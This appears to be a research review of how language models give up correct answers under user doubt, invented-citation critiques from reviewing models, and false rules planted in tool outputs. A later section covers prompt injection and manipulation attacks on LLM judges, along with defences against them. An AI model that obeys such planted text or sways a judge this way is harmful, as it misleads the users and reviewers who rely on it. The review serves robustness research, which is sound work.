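When the user only expressed doubt, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers in Lee's long-reply test, but Qwen2.5-7B corrected only 15% in Tran's. Reply length could account for much of this gap. Tran's messages mostly asked for brief answers and never asked for reasoning, and Lee's model corrected only 12.3% when it had 96 tokens for its reply. Tran removed the request for brevity in one condition, but the user also supplied the right answer in that condition, so it doesn't test whether reasoning helps when the user only expresses doubt. Tran accepts that step-by-step reconsideration might correct some persistent errors.

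The type of question also matters. In a four-option test the right answer is among the choices, so a model that rejects its first, wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. A trivia question requires the model to recall a name, and reasoning won't usually recover a fact it never learned. But Tran also used school mathematics problems, which a model can work out, and asking again for a short answer corrected only 14 of 188 errors. This suggests that reply length is at least part of the explanation.

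Reply length does not explain why Tran's model lost 60% of its right answers and Lee's lost 8% to 14%, because shorter replies did not make Lee's model give in more often. Seeing the answer options may have helped Lee's model keep its answer, or the gap may come from differences in the models and wordings. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* behaved more like Tran's, abandoning over 40% of their right answers and correcting about 13% of their wrong ones. Settling this would require giving one model questions with and without visible options, at both reply lengths, with a neutral re-ask at each.

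### Fabricated support and repetition

An adversary can also invent support for a wrong answer or keep repeating it. In October, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) compared these tactics in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, using eight recent models with reasoning switched off, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed the same target answer or opinion three times. In one condition, the user only repeated it. In the other twelve, the user added an opening to the same message, such as a false appeal to authority, an invented history or an emotional appeal.

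Plain repetition led models to adopt the target answer in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies and 13.2% for emotional appeals. These rates don't measure how often models abandoned correct answers, because the questions include personal choices and political opinions with no right answer. For the same models and questions, adding fallacies or emotional appeals reduced adoption by more than 3 percentage points.

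Of the adoptions that lasted to the end, 84.0% began after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. However, a model's response in one round may not predict its response in the next. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports that, of four models, Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often at first (23.6%) but got worse in 31.6% of cases after a second counterargument. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 recovered in about half of cases.

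A plain false statement was also the most effective pressure in *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, August 2026), a study of five reasoning models that can read images. When the pressure came with the question, a plain statement of the wrong answer changed 58% of the answers the models had got right without it, compared with 45% for claimed authority and 40% for claimed consensus. When the pressure came as a reply to the model's first answer, the plain statement still had the highest average, at 52%. Some of the pathology questions had only two possible answers, so any changed answer on those counts as agreement with the user.

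The clinical study *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with three rounds of pressure over medical questions. GPT-4o abandoned 16.2% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again, 58.1% when the user said another answer was safer, 63.1% when the user gave a plausible but false medical argument, and 96.2% when the user posed as a senior doctor.

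These results don't necessarily conflict. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues kept the pushed answer the same and varied only the support for it. In the clinical study's mildest condition, the user only asked for a check, so comparing it with the senior doctor condition mixes the effects of rank and open disagreement. GPT-4o is also much older than the models in the October test. On present evidence, fabricated support adds little once a user has given a current model a wrong answer, but nobody has repeated the clinical comparison on current models with the wrong answer held constant.

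### Which models and answers give way

Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their main test used 240 short moral scenarios, so it measures changes in the models' answers rather than errors. The figures below exclude changes that also occurred in the control.

Models' resistance to doubt was almost unrelated to their resistance to an opposing opinion. Across ten of the models, the rankings on these two measures had an average correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38.1 points, while mild doubt moved them by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved less under the opposing opinion (13.1 points) than under doubt (21.7), and Opus 5 hardly moved under either. The rankings agreed more when the models had to answer yes or no, but this is partly an artefact of pressure also pushing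 the models towards the word "no".

Pressure moved verdicts most on scenarios where a model's answers already varied. Huang and Zhang sampled 21 answers to each scenario before applying pressure. Opposing opinions moved verdicts about 40 points more on scenarios where those answers were clearly split than on those where all 21 agreed. But unanimous scenarios were so common that they accounted for about half of the total movement in the three models most affected by opinions.

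A model can have a low flip rate either because user pushback shifts its preferences little or because it strongly preferred its original answer to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a flip as a shift toward the suggested answer that is larger than the original answer's initial lead. To separate the two causes, the study compares shifts only among items with similar initial leads.

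How hard the user's claim is to check also has a large effect. In tests by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, models adopted false answers to well-established factual questions only 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, they adopted 6.4% of wrong answers that a single clue could refute, but 48.0% of those that took 12 or 16 clues to refute. Most of these concessions came on puzzles the models could not solve. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they could rarely find the solution, and 3.5% of the time when they usually could. Because the tests had no neutral re-ask, some of the concessions on puzzles the models could rarely solve may be fresh guesses that happened to match the user's answer.

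Reasoning removed these concessions in the two models tested with it. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of the harder puzzles before any pressure, up from 24.4%, and never adopted a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 solved all the harder puzzles it completed and never adopted a wrong answer either, compared with an adoption rate of 19.2% without reasoning. However, some of its longest replies exceeded the token limit and are missing from the results. In the conversations observed both with and without reasoning, its adoption rate fell by 7.8 points.

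#### Checking and deferring

Reasoning helps a model keep a correct answer under pushback only if the model uses it to check the user's claim. The models that Islam and colleagues tested all reasoned before answering, yet many adopted the user's error in their reasoning. When the experimenters restored a model's own earlier reasoning on visual mathematics problems, 79.2% of the answers it had changed became correct again.

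In an arithmetic test by Huang and Zhang, two models responded to the same pressure in opposite ways. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies. Under most of the polite challenges, that rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84.6% of the replies with calculations ended on the right answer. Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points under an opposing opinion. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without calculating, and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Both models would have a high flip rate, which would not show that pushback improved Sonnet's answers and made Haiku's worse.

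An apology is a poor sign of whether a model has dropped its claim. In a study published in September 2026, Alnasser and colleagues collected 32,340 replies from 14 models whose claims had been challenged. The models apologised in 33% of replies, and in 59% of those they kept their original claim. The share of replies in which a model abandoned its claim outright ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B, an older small model. Models replaced the old claim with a new one in only 1.5% of replies, which fits the view that expressing doubt without offering an alternative does more to make a model less sure of its answer than to move it to a particular new one. The judges and human raters often disagreed about how far a claim had changed, so the finer categories are less reliable than the basic distinction between keeping a claim and dropping it.

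### Firmness and openness to correction

Models can be trained to keep their answers when challenged, but this can make them harder to correct. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of a stronger model keeping right answers under clinical pressure. Over three rounds, the model kept 1.55% of its right answers before training and 99.84% after. When trained only on the stronger model's reasoning, without the pressure, it kept 6.38%, so it mainly had to learn how to respond to the challenge.

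They then gave the models valid evidence against the models' wrong answers and compared their own method, R-FT, with two earlier ones. In the combined score, a model succeeds when it keeps a right answer despite pushback that offers no valid evidence, or corrects a wrong answer after seeing valid evidence.

| Training method | Combined score | Wrong answers corrected after valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
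| R-FT | 90.0% | 59.7% |
| PBT | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| DuET-PD | 35.7% | 98.0% |

R-FT ignored valid evidence in about 40% of the cases that called for a change. Its combined score is high partly because around three quarters of first answers were right, which gives more weight to keeping an answer than to correcting it. The separate rates for keeping and correcting answers imply that R-FT would stay ahead unless fewer than about a third of first answers were right. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it can't show how much the training reduced openness to valid evidence. A doctor with new test results would care more about the 40% than about the combined score.

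Cruder interventions show the same trade-off. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations to discourage it from changing its answers, in a test where the model had to answer without reasoning. The rate of caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate of corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not improve. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference with 96-token replies.

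### Where the tendency comes from

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic during that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The developers had published versions of each model from pretraining on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training. Three benchmarks measured whether the models abandoned right answers, agreed with a user's opinions, and flattered users when giving personal advice.

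Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. The fine-tuned versions scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained ones in all nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average. Models that had only been pretrained abandoned right answers most often. In OLMo 3, the rate was 78.4% after pretraining, 60.5% after fine-tuning and 63.8% after preference training.

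Those early rates may partly reflect instability, since models fresh from pretraining are poor at holding a conversation and the benchmark didn't include a neutral repeat of the question. The fine-tuning data also included text from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so preferences could have influenced the three models before their own preference training. The results are evidence against preference training being the main cause in these models, but they are compatible with Sharma and colleagues' findings on people's ratings. In all three, the preferred responses in the training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

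#### Separate mechanisms for doubt and opinion

A user's stated opinion and doubt alone appear to work differently inside a model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) examines three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions they answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. The experimenters copied internal activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it, one component at a time, to find which ones restored the right answer.

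In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the position where the model would answer. This happened at around layer 12 of 32, before the model began retrieving an answer at layer 17. A small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carried the opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

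Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user gave the opinion in a later turn, and also when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four did when the user merely expressed doubt. Several of the heads specific to doubt carried information about the model's original right answer, which suggests they suppress that answer. This would fit Tran's results, in which doubt disrupted right answers without supplying a replacement. But the evidence for suppression is indirect, and Chen and colleagues have not tested whether larger models work the same way.

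## False critiques from a reviewing model

In many systems the objection comes from a second model, or from the same model in a reviewing role, rather than from the user. Such a critic can easily write a detailed argument against any draft, and developers add it assuming that its critiques are usually worth following. The model that revises the draft must accept or reject each critique without information about whether the critic is honest or competent.

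Honest critics are wrong fairly often. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (September 2026), GPT-5.4 judged proposed answers to geometry problems without seeing the reasoning behind them. Of the answers it rejected with high confidence, only 78.4% were wrong. An honest critic can also pass on false claims from material it has read. A model that accepts false critiques is therefore at risk even if nobody is attacking it.

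### Intent and knowledge

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, June 2025), the most systematic study of false critiques, classifies critics by their intent and knowledge. A constructive critic tries to correct mistakes, an always-critical one objects to every answer, and a malicious one objects only when the answer is right. A critic may have no knowledge to draw on, may rely on what a language model learned in training, or may search the web for evidence.

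Ming and colleagues left out constructive critics, which earlier research had covered, and tested the other two at all three levels of knowledge. The critic with no knowledge used a stock expression of doubt. The critic with internal knowledge wrote an argument against the answer and could invent support for it. One version cited made-up studies and experts in a scholarly tone, and the other argued directly and conversationally. The third critic quoted real web pages.

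The models were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 32B, GPT-4o and the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. In most tests the same model wrote both the answers and the critiques. When revising, it was instructed to assess the critique and change its answer only if warranted, so the results already reflect a mild defence.

### One round of criticism

Baseless doubt was enough to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 96.5% to 76.0%. Qwen2.5 lost about 6 points and o4-mini about 5.

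The table shows how accuracy changed when a malicious critic made up support for its objections. This critic objects only to right answers, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from right answers that became wrong. Dividing that drop by the initial accuracy gives the cave rate, the share of right answers that the model abandoned. WinoGrande asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

| Test | Model | First accuracy | After invented citations | After conversational argument | Cave rates |
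|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 32B | 95.3% | 66.3% | 66.4% | 30%, 30% |
| ARC-Challenge | GPT-4o | 96.5% | 52.6% | 61.6% | 45%, 36% |
| ARC-Challenge | o3-mini | 97.2% | 92.1% | 85.6% | 5%, 12% |
| ARC-Challenge | o4-mini | 97.6% | 94.6% | 90.5% | 3%, 7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5 32B | 38.3% | 13.1% | 9.8% | 66%, 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 44.1% | 18.4% | 17.7% | 58%, 60% |
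| GPQA Diamond | o3-mini | 70.0% | 51.2% | 49.5% | 27%, 29% |
| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini | 68.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 15%, 21% |
| WinoGrande | Qwen2.5 32B | 72.4% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 52%, 60% |
| WinoGrande | GPT-4o | 87.1% | 31.8% | 40.4% | 63%, 54% |
| WinoGrande | o3-mini | 88.5% | 79.7% | 62.9% | 10%, 29% |
| WinoGrande | o4-mini | 91.3% | 84.6% | 71.7% | 7%, 21% |

Invented citations roughly doubled GPT-4o's loss on ARC-Challenge compared with baseless doubt, but did not have this effect on o4-mini, which lost 3 points. Ming and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two styles, which is right for the models overall. But the two reasoning models lost more to the conversational malicious critic on all four tests, including SimpleQA. Perhaps they gave less weight to unfamiliar studies, though the experiment can't confirm this.

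The reasoning models' resistance also depended on the questions. o4-mini gave up right answers three to five times as often on GPQA as on ARC-Challenge. Some of the right answers it gave up on GPQA were probably lucky guesses, as in Hussain and Nielbo's tests. Ming and colleagues also didn't re-ask the questions neutrally, so these rates have no baseline.

### Justified and unjustified objections

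The always-critical critic also objects to wrong answers, so it can prompt useful corrections. After a critique with invented citations, GPT-4o corrected 58% of its wrong answers on ARC-Challenge, 31% on GPQA and 4% on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, it corrected more, 15%, after baseless doubt. This may be because a detailed false argument draws the model towards another wrong answer, while baseless doubt prompts it to try recalling the answer again.

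WinoGrande shows most clearly whether a model can tell a justified objection from a false one. It has only two options, so a model that rejects its answer must pick the other. Qwen2.5 switched on 48% of its wrong answers and 52% of its right ones after invented citations, and on 60% of both after the conversational argument. It apparently switched because it was criticised, whether or not its first answer was right. After invented citations, o4-mini switched on 44% of its wrong answers but only 7% of its right ones. A high recovery rate on this test is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the cave rate, the share of right answers abandoned, is much lower.

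In one case, a critic that always found fault raised accuracy. Gemma went from 32.6% to 36.7% on GPQA after conversational critiques. It corrected 25.5% of its wrong answers and abandoned about 40% of its right ones, and those rates raise accuracy when the starting accuracy is below about 39%.

### Critiques that cite real web pages

Ming and colleagues built a benchmark called WAFER-QA to test models against critics that cite evidence. For each question, taken from existing tests, an agent running GPT-4.1 searched the web three times for evidence supporting an answer other than the official one. They kept a question only if all three searches found plausible evidence. The benchmark has 574 questions that come with a passage containing the answer and 708 that don't. The critic's material is stored in advance, so every model gets the same evidence.

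Only about a third of the sampled questions remained, even though Ming and colleagues had already excluded subjects such as abstract algebra, where they expected no credible evidence for a wrong answer. A critic limited to genuine sources could therefore use this tactic on only a minority of questions.

On the remaining questions, most of the models lost more than half their accuracy after one critique. They included o3-mini, which had lost far less when the support was invented. The drop was smaller for o4-mini. Real sources may be more persuasive than invented ones, but the questions also differed. WAFER-QA contains only questions for which someone could find evidence against the official answer, while the critiques with invented support covered ordinary test questions. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to use both kinds of critique on the same WAFER-QA questions.

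#### When changing the answer is defensible

One question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The official answer is plastic soda bottles, and the alternative is aluminium cans. The evidence for the cans is that a refinery in Washington State makes calcined coke from crude oil and ships it to aluminium smelters, which need it to produce metal for cans. The bottles are still the better answer, because the plastic itself comes from petroleum. But the evidence is relevant, so a model that changes its answer after reading it makes a different kind of mistake from one that accepts an invented study. A careful reviser might say that both answers are defensible.

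On the questions without passages, Ming and colleagues told models to give several answers or point out the ambiguity where appropriate. After an always-critical critique, the share of replies that did so ranged from 13.7% for Gemma to 26.7% for Qwen2.5, with o4-mini at 18.9%. These low rates show that models tend to settle on one answer even with this instruction, but people would need to judge the questions to establish how often a second answer was reasonable.

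Accuracy fell in much the same way on the questions with passages, which are a better test of error because the passage should settle the answer. The low recovery rates on WAFER-QA (7.5% to 20.6%) are less informative. The critic's evidence always supports an answer other than the official one, so a model that began with a wrong answer got no help in finding the right one.

WAFER-QA could also measure targeted steering, since the alternative answer is fixed before the model sees the question. But its main results include only accuracy, not how often models adopted that alternative.

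### Repeated criticism and stronger critics

Ming and colleagues also ran the always-critical critic for four rounds. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 fell and rose in alternate rounds, and one of the most common patterns was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The five most common patterns for o4-mini showed no such alternation. Answers that were wrong at first also switched back and forth. On GPQA, Qwen2.5 had corrected 15.0% of them after two rounds, 29.2% after three and 14.2% after four.

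They interpret the alternation as a sign that the models were unsure of these answers. But a model that always complies would alternate too, because a critic that rejects everything would also reject its wrong revision and send it back to its first answer. Either way, the score depends on the round in which the loop stops. Unlike this critic, an adversary who wanted a particular answer would have no reason to keep objecting once the model gave it.

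The effect of having GPT-4.1 write the critiques for Qwen2.5 depended on their style. When the malicious critiques included invented citations, Qwen2.5's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 57.2% with GPT-4.1 as the critic and 66.3% when it criticised itself. On WinoGrande, the corresponding figures were 18.8% and 34.8%. When the critiques were conversational, changing the critic made a difference of at most 2 points. A more capable model probably writes more convincing scholarly arguments, but with only one pair of models, some other difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 could also explain the effect.

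### What a malicious critic has to know

To make a critic object only to correct answers, an attacker must know which answers are correct. An experimenter can look them up, but a real adversary often can't, and may be less able than the model to solve hard problems. Ming and colleagues therefore consider the always-critical critic the more realistic threat.

Knowing the right answer does not seem to make the critique more persuasive. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o ended at 54.6% after always-critical critiques with invented citations and at 52.6% after malicious ones. The always-critical critiques led GPT-4o to correct 58.3% of the 3.5% of answers it had got wrong, which accounts almost exactly for the 2-point difference. The same calculation roughly explains the difference on the other tests. The malicious critic does more damage only because it doesn't challenge wrong answers. This matters little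 on an easy test, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by a further 15.5 points on GPQA.

Accuracy can only fall under the malicious critic, so it is informative only alongside the rate at which the model corrects wrong drafts after a critique. The same is true of the cave rate.

Neither critic represents an adversary who wants a particular outcome, such as a certain diagnosis or the approval of a certain supplier. Such an adversary needs only to object to every draft that differs from the one they want and argue for that one, which they can do without knowing the right answer.

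#### Newer models

The models in these tests were current in April 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the full design on newer ones. Smaller studies show that some newer models still give way. *ReCrit* (May 2026) reports that critic feedback lowered Qwen3-max's accuracy on biology questions from 51.16% to 48.84%, and that 6.98% of its initially right answers became wrong. These percentages equal 22, 21 and 3 out of 43, so the last is probably a share of all questions. If so, the model abandoned 3 of its 22 initially right answers, a cave rate of about 14%. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that misleading suggestions worked on all nine frontier reasoning models tested, although most resisted better than ordinary models.

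### Wrong verdicts and corrupted diagnoses

A critique usually combines a verdict that the draft is wrong with a diagnosis of the error. Experiments on the training method in *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) vary these two parts. The method trains small models to solve mathematics problems using written feedback. When all eight of a model's attempts at a problem failed, GPT-4o described the main error and how to fix it, without giving the answer, and the model tried again.

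After training, each model received one round of feedback on its solutions. In "verdict only", the model was told whether its solution was right. In "wrong verdict", the written feedback was based on the opposite of the true verdict, and in "corrupted diagnosis", the feedback described the wrong problems. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average scores over eight mathematics and science tests. GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers, and Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that also trains on critiques.

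| Training | No feedback | Verdict only | Wrong verdict | Corrupted diagnosis | Full, accurate feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2% | 62.7% | 58.7% | not tested | 64.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.9% | not tested | 67.1% |
| MulFeRL without feedback slot | 66.8% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 70.2% |
| MulFeRL | 68.4% | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

False feedback lowered these models' scores by only 1 to 3 points on average, far less than malicious critiques lowered those of GPT-4o or Qwen2.5. The procedure explains much of this small drop. The model was told to solve the problem again from scratch, using the feedback only as hints, and was not shown the old solution. GPT-4o was also told not to give a final answer, so the feedback did not point to a particular wrong one. These precautions are sensible in a real loop, but they mean the experiment reveals little about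 loops where the model can still see its draft.

Losses on some tests were larger than the averages. On TheoremQA, which asks questions that require applying theorems, a wrong verdict lowered the GRPO model's score from 49.9% to 39.8%. The full MulFeRL model lost 3.2 points there, and the version without the feedback slot lost 7.9. The slot is a marked place at the start of the reasoning trace where the model learned to expect feedback. Training with clearly marked feedback may have taught the model to treat it as advice. Without that training, putting outside feedback in the reasoning trace could be risky, because Tsui found that models correct errors less readily in their own text than in a user's message.

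Wrong verdicts did slightly more damage than corrupted diagnoses, but the difference was under 1 point in the full model, about the size of the variation between runs. The two conditions also overlap, since feedback based on a wrong verdict will usually contain a false diagnosis too. Flipping the verdict also makes the reviewing model criticise right solutions and approve wrong ones, and an average score doesn't separate the right answers lost from the corrections missed.

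#### The effect of the verdict alone

Two other studies suggest that being told an answer is wrong can do much of the harm. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (February 2026), GPT-5.2 gave up 20% of its right answers when a message only asked if it was sure. The test used only 20 right answers per model, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Critiques of the structure of its reasoning caused few such changes, which the paper attributes to a phrase saying the earlier answer was wrong. These critiques were also honest, so there was little to criticize when the reasoning was sound.

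*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026) tests fixed verdicts on models trained for chemistry and includes the control that Ming and colleagues lacked, a neutral review. Each model received its first answer back with a message calling it right or wrong, regardless of whether it was. When the message said the answer was wrong, the models abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers and corrected about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, losses and gains would balance at an accuracy of roughly 16% to 21%, well below the 28% to 41% that the models scored after a neutral review. Compared with the neutral review, the negative verdict lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points after the first stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 after the third. Models gave up right answers most readily after preference training.

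### A critic that always says the same thing

In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (August 2026) found a case in which a constant false verdict accompanied better results. Models attempted each problem for up to 20 rounds and could see all their earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini were told after every attempt that the answer was incorrect or, in another condition, that it was correct. The table compares this with feedback the models wrote themselves.

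| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | o4-mini, AIME 2025 | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Model's own, with voting | 91.1% | 88.9% | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| Always "incorrect", with voting | 89.7% | 86.7% | 82.8% | 77.8% |

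The only improvement over the model's own feedback came from GPT-5 mini on GPQA with voting, which takes the most common answer from the first several valid attempts. Constant rejection scored 82.8% there, against 80.4% for the model's own feedback, a difference of about five of the 198 questions. Without voting, constant rejection lowered o4-mini's score by 6 to 8 points.

Tu and colleagues suggest that constant rejection makes a model recheck its work, while constant approval makes it overconfident. The results for o4-mini on AIME fit this, but on GPQA approval did less harm than rejection. Majority voting could explain the one gain more simply. A model whose answers are always marked incorrect will produce more varied attempts, and the vote can benefit from that variety even if many of the attempts are worse.

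The scores also make the loop look more robust than it would be in use. Each score is the best result from 20 rounds, and choosing that round requires the answer key. If accuracy rose and fell as it did for GPT-4o under repeated criticism, reporting only the best round would hide most of the damage. A constant message is also easier to discount than an adversary's objections to only some drafts, because several rounds of the same verdict reveal the pattern.

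### Training models to assess critiques

Developers can train a model to check a critique before using it. In March 2025, Yun, Oh and colleagues did this for summaries in *ReFeed*. They had QwQ-32B write out how it weighed feedback on a summary and rejected mistaken points, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,700 of the examples in which the summary improved. They report that the trained model coped well with noisy feedback, but the noise came from an automatic evaluator's ordinary mistakes, not from feedback designed to mislead.

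*ReCrit* uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on how the answer changed between the first attempt and the revision, not just on whether the final answer was right. Kumar and colleagues used a similar reward in SCoRe, but in *ReCrit* a critic comments between the two attempts. Accuracy after critic feedback improved for Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on three sets of science questions, but higher accuracy alone doesn't measure resistance to false critiques.

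### The same claim from a user or a tool

A model might trust a statement differently depending on where it comes from. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, December 2025) tested this on 11 models that carry out tasks by calling software functions, using 197 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark. In some runs, the user's message falsely claimed, either confidently or tentatively, that a certain function would do the job. In others, a tool's output included a note with a false rule about which function to use. A model counted as complying if it called the suggested function at least once in the same turn.

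On average, models complied with 36.3% of confident claims from users, 27.7% of tentative ones and 27.8% of the notes in tool output. A model had reworded the same claims in both tones, so the comparison between confident and tentative claims is fairly clean, and a confident tone alone added almost 9 percentage points.

The comparison between users and tools is much less clean. The users' claims covered three kinds of situation, while the tools' notes appeared only where most of the available functions changed data. The notes also stated a rule instead of recommending a way to do the task. A note appeared only after the model called a particular function, but the rate is calculated over all 197 tasks. If many runs never made that call, the rate understates how often models obeyed a note they had seen.

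Nine of the 11 models followed confident user claims more often than tool notes, but Qwen3 32B followed 41.1% of the tool notes and 34.5% of the confident claims, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern. These results don't support a general claim that models follow users more readily than tools. Testing that would require putting the same sentence in a user message and in a tool note, at the same point in the task, and counting only the runs in which it appeared.

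The study also shows that the final outcome alone is not enough to measure an agent's compliance. Among tasks that succeeded both with and without the tool note, models still called the suggested function in 14.5% of cases. An agent might read private records or change a setting on the way to a correct result, and a benchmark that scored only the result would count that run as unaffected.

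## Text that misleads the reviewer

Misleading text can lead a critic to a wrong verdict even when no one has tampered with the critic itself. Suppose a company has a model draft an assessment of a supplier's proposal, then uses a second model call to check the assessment against the proposal. The supplier has no access to the critic, but it wrote most of the text the critic reads.

A language model receives its instructions and the material under review as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where the proposal begins and ends, and training can make a model give those labels weight, but the proposal can still affect how the model carries out its instructions. The supplier could exploit this through prompt injection, by embedding instructions to the reviewer in the proposal. The supplier could also add superficial features that raise the proposal's score without improving it. *Security in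 LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, lists length and appeals to authority among the features that can sway a model's verdict. A filter has some chance of catching embedded instructions, since instructions to the reviewer don't belong in a proposal, but superficial features are harder to catch because they look like ordinary writing.

### Measuring a manipulated score

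Most of the evidence concerns models used as judges, which score one response or choose the better of two. Li, Xu and colleagues introduced a robustness test called RobustJudge in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (June 2025) and later extended it to newer models, including GPT-5. The attacker can write only its own response, and can't change the judge's instructions or see competing responses. Some of the 15 attacks insert fixed text, while others use feedback from the judge or a stand-in model.

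The test covers eight tasks in translation, summarisation, programming, logic, mathematics and factual recall. For each question, a weak model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people confirmed that it was poor. Because an attack may also change an answer's quality, Li and colleagues subtract that change from the change in the judge's score:

manipulation = (change in score ÷ 10) − (change in measured quality)

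Scores run up to 10, and quality is measured separately on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack on a single score succeeds if the result is positive. When the judge compares two answers, the attack succeeds if the judge does not prefer the good reference answer.

On translation, the strongest attack succeeded in 94.6% of single-score trials and 51.1% of comparisons. The single-score formula also counts a success when the inserted text makes an answer worse and the judge's score stays the same, so 94.6% is not the share of scores that rose. In a wider test of ten judges, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 82.8% of the time, but the average manipulation was only 0.118, or about 1.2 points out of 10. The comparison rate is not corrected for mistakes the judge would make without an attack. Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would also fail half the time.

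Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the comparison rate was 74.0% for code summaries, 69.6% for text summaries and 35.3% for translation, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. A judge of summaries weighs partly subjective qualities, so superficial features can have more influence. The choice of judge can matter as much as the task. On mathematics, the rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

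### The prompt template and the judge

A template is the fixed instructions a judge is given for assessing a response. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on translation with three published templates and one they had tuned for robustness. The table shows how often each judge failed to prefer the better translation.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
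| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

The Arena-Hard template protected Llama completely and Mistral hardly at all. The tuned template was the best for Qwen and Mistral but the worst for OpenChat, even though it was tuned with OpenChat as the judge, on one language pair. Both templates tell the judge to write its own answer first, so that step evidently doesn't guarantee resistance. A critic's robustness under one prompt is therefore poor evidence of its robustness under another.

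Specialised or stronger judges were not reliably safer. Attacks succeeded about 75.5% of the time against both general-purpose models and models trained for judging, and they shifted the trained judges' scores about twice as much. Attacks on the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B succeeded 92.1% of the time.

Defences that blocked more attacks usually made the judge less useful. Without a defence, attacks on translation succeeded about 60% of the time. Marking off the response with delimiters or repeating the judge's instructions made no real improvement. A model that screened responses for attacks cut the rate to 27% but also rejected a third of honest responses. Breaking the text into different tokens cut it to 17% but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring.

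### Other ways to reach a judge

The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues covers attackers with other kinds of access. The table gives the year of each experiment.

| What the attacker can write | Judges | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| One response, without seeing its competitors (2024) | Four open models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet | Success in 89–99% of trials on the open models, 79% on GPT-4 and 88% on Claude 3 Sonnet |
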